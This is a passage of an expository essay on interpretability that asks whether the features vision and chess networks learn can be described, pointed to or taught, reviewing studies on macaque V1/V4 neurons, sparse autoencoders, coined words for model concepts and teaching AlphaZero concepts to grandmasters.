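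"This pattern" is also vaguer than "that shade", which directs the listener to the chip's colour rather than its shape. According to Bermúdez and Cahen (2024), in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, McDowell later switched to phrases like "coloured thus" after critics objected to the general term in "that shade", but the new phrases still specify colour. In a picture with both eyes and fur, "this pattern" could mean either, whereas "this texture, on any object" would rule out the eyes.

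Pointing is more useful when everyone has the same pictures. A decorator can order paint by its number on a colour chart, and a supplier with the same chart knows which shade to send. Researchers could number their feature pictures in the same way and write that "feature 27 raises the score for 'Labrador retriever'". A reader who had the catalogue and had learned to recognise feature 27 could use that sentence to make predictions. But most of the explanation would be in the catalogue, and the reader would have to learn each entry by eye.

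### Describing monkey neurons in words

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (May 2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues tested how much of a visual pattern a description can capture. They studied biological neurons in macaque monkeys. Of these, 438 were in V1, an early visual area whose cells respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and 205 were in V4, a later area whose cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

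The researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's responses from recordings of monkeys viewing photographs. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. For neurons active enough at rest to be suppressed, they also took the 15 that activated it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that processes images and text, captioned the photographs in detail and condensed each set of captions into a short description. An image generator then made new pictures from each description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

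The descriptions reliably captured what drives a neuron, such as a glossy, eye-like shape, but often failed to specify its position, size or angle. The researchers therefore had a computer shift, resize and rotate each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. They did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table gives the share of neurons whose best picture reached each threshold, set relative to the neuron's responses to natural photographs.

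| Area | Threshold | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Strongest 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Strongest 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Weakest 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Strongest 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Strongest 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Weakest 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The computer search alone can't explain these results, since random photographs went through it too, but it does make the descriptions look better than they were. If a V1 neuron responds to stripes at 30°, the description "stripes" can succeed once a computer has tried many rotations, even though it leaves out the angle, which is most of what there is to know about the neuron. Counting only the best picture also favors vague descriptions, because they need just one picture to succeed by chance.

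The researchers also left out neurons whose responses the twins predicted poorly, which removed 48% of those recorded in V4. They didn't show the generated pictures to monkeys. All the models had learned from similar photographs, so the descriptions might do worse on other kinds of images.

The clearest failure was in describing what suppresses V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest three possible causes related to language: the text that models learn from may seldom include exact angles or stripe spacing, current models may be unable to represent or draw such details even when a prompt includes them, or language itself may be too coarse. They can't tell these causes apart, and they add that many different patterns may suppress the same neuron, in which case no single description would cover them all.

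The limits of language are the least convincing of these explanations for V1. Neuroscientists already describe V1 neurons well with Gabor functions, which are formulas for a small patch of stripes, and "stripes at 30°, two millimetres apart" gives the angle and spacing in plain English. Lad and colleagues also noticed that descriptions of position and angle improved from one generation of models to the next, which would not have happened if English were the obstacle.

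Another of their measurements suggests where the loss occurs. They calculated how similar each pair of neurons is in activity, then checked whether the photographs that activate the neurons most, or the texts about them, show the same pattern of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| What they compared with neural activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
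| Detailed captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Different models measured similarity between pictures and similarity between texts, so the drop in correlation from photographs to captions is hard to interpret. The step from captions to short descriptions is easier to interpret because both are text. At that step, the correlation did not fall in V4, but it fell by more than half in V1. The long captions had evidently kept much of what distinguishes one V1 neuron from another, and Gemini lost it when condensing them. This is still an obstacle because an explanation in words has to be short, but it is a limit of short descriptions written by current models more than of language.

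### Is the fault in the words, the units or the network?

If language is too coarse, people should be able to recognise features that they can't describe. Colin and colleagues found some features like this, but such features don't seem to be the main problem. Across six models, those with features that were hard to describe also tended to have features that were hard to point to. Average pointing scores correlated at 0.84 with how well descriptions fit the images and at 0.82 with how far people agreed. People can click on a photograph without using words, so much of the difficulty seems to arise before they start looking for a word. With only six models, though, this evidence is suggestive at best.

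The difficulty may instead arise because the tools pick the wrong units. Superposition is a reason to expect this of single channels, and people found NMF directions easier to recognise. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem, but people who described the features these found still agreed only partly. The tools could still be at fault, because sparse autoencoders can also pick bad units, such as the feature for years ending in 7.

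The remaining explanation is that the model's features differ from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which drive the network's stronger play. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack. They may also hold the same human concepts in a form that is harder to read out, so the drop alone doesn't show that non-human concepts have replaced them.

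Colin and colleagues found that vision models that share people's broad categories also tend to have features that people understand. They found no such link for models that agree with people about fine perceptual similarities. Both results fit the idea that features are easiest to understand when they follow categories people already use, but they come from the same six models.

To tell the diagnoses apart, researchers could take a single feature that people find hard to name and run three tests on it.

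| Test | Words are too coarse | The unit is wrong | The feature differs from human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| People point to it in new images | They succeed | They fail, or learn a list of unrelated things | They fail at first |
| Researchers try a different unit | Little changes | Pointing and naming both improve | Little changes |
| People practise for a long time with feedback | They can already recognise it | They get better at remembering the list | They come to recognise one pattern |

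The reason probably varies from feature to feature. There was no word for what high-low frequency detectors respond to. The ResNet-50 channel that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs seems to be a poor choice of unit to describe. GoogLeNet's curve detectors have a good name, but they differ from human vision in their sensitivity to barely visible changes. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

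### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they propose coining words for machine concepts. A new word would be quicker to use than a paragraph of description, and people could combine it with the words they already have.

Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to reduce confirmation bias. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label it with a version of "sentiment" marked as the machine's, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in unknown ways. The same precaution could help with a fur detector that someone has called "dog".

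One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions stifle communication. Without the word "house", for example, there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good defence of new words as abbreviations, but it helps less with an alien abstraction, for which nobody can write the long description.

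Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. Others expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, but the low scores of the four vision foundation models give little support to that view.

To show that new words can work, Hewitt and colleagues added some to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained only the new word's list, E, and left the rest of the model unchanged:

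minimise over E the average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y₁ is a preferred answer and y₂ is a rejected one. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give y₁ rather than y₂, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two answers.

One new word stood for variety. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the number 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied and sharply raised its chance of finding the number. Another word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length, which it had never done without the word.

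Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine, and only one experiment tried to convey a machine's concept to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for whatever distinguished those it scored highest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive, richly worded one. When they asked for one that was extremely not "good", Gemma refused to give a recipe. Its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 over 50 answers of the first kind and 3.2 over 50 of the second.

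The word seems to pick out something real in the model. But people learned its meaning by reading the answers and describing them in existing words such as "effusive", so the experiment is weak evidence that a new word can teach anyone a new concept. The method also has no direct equivalent in GoogLeNet, which doesn't take text as input. Only people could use a new word for one of its features, as with "high-low frequency detector".

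People can also learn only so many words, and sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features. Hewitt and colleagues point out that words survive only if they are useful in many situations, and words for most narrow features would not be.

### Teaching by example

People can also learn a concept from examples before anyone names it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

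The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that were stronger along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which mostly chose different moves in the relevant positions, could learn the concept from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests, so the results apply to concepts selected for being teachable.

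Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

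All four grandmasters improved after studying the solutions. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The sample is small, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of the concept than from random positions.

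The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and a player couldn't choose a move from the label they tried, roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". So the study is some evidence that people can learn to use a machine's concept without adequate words for it.

The chess study is weaker evidence about abstractions that are entirely unfamiliar to people, because its concepts often combined ideas the players already knew in new ways, such as giving up the queen for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate one. One grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural".

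Teaching visual features this way would probably be harder. The grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, but nobody has comparable experience with GoogLeNet's channels. The machine-learning experts whom Borowski and colleagues tested did no better than lay people. AlphaZero's solutions also included the moves that followed, which helped the players see why a plan worked, while a set of top-activating photographs includes nothing equivalent.

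Even if the teaching succeeded, the learner would first only recognize the concept, and would have an explanation only if they could then pass it on in words. Schut and colleagues asked the grandmasters to write down their reasoning, but did not test whether another player could learn the concept from what they wrote.
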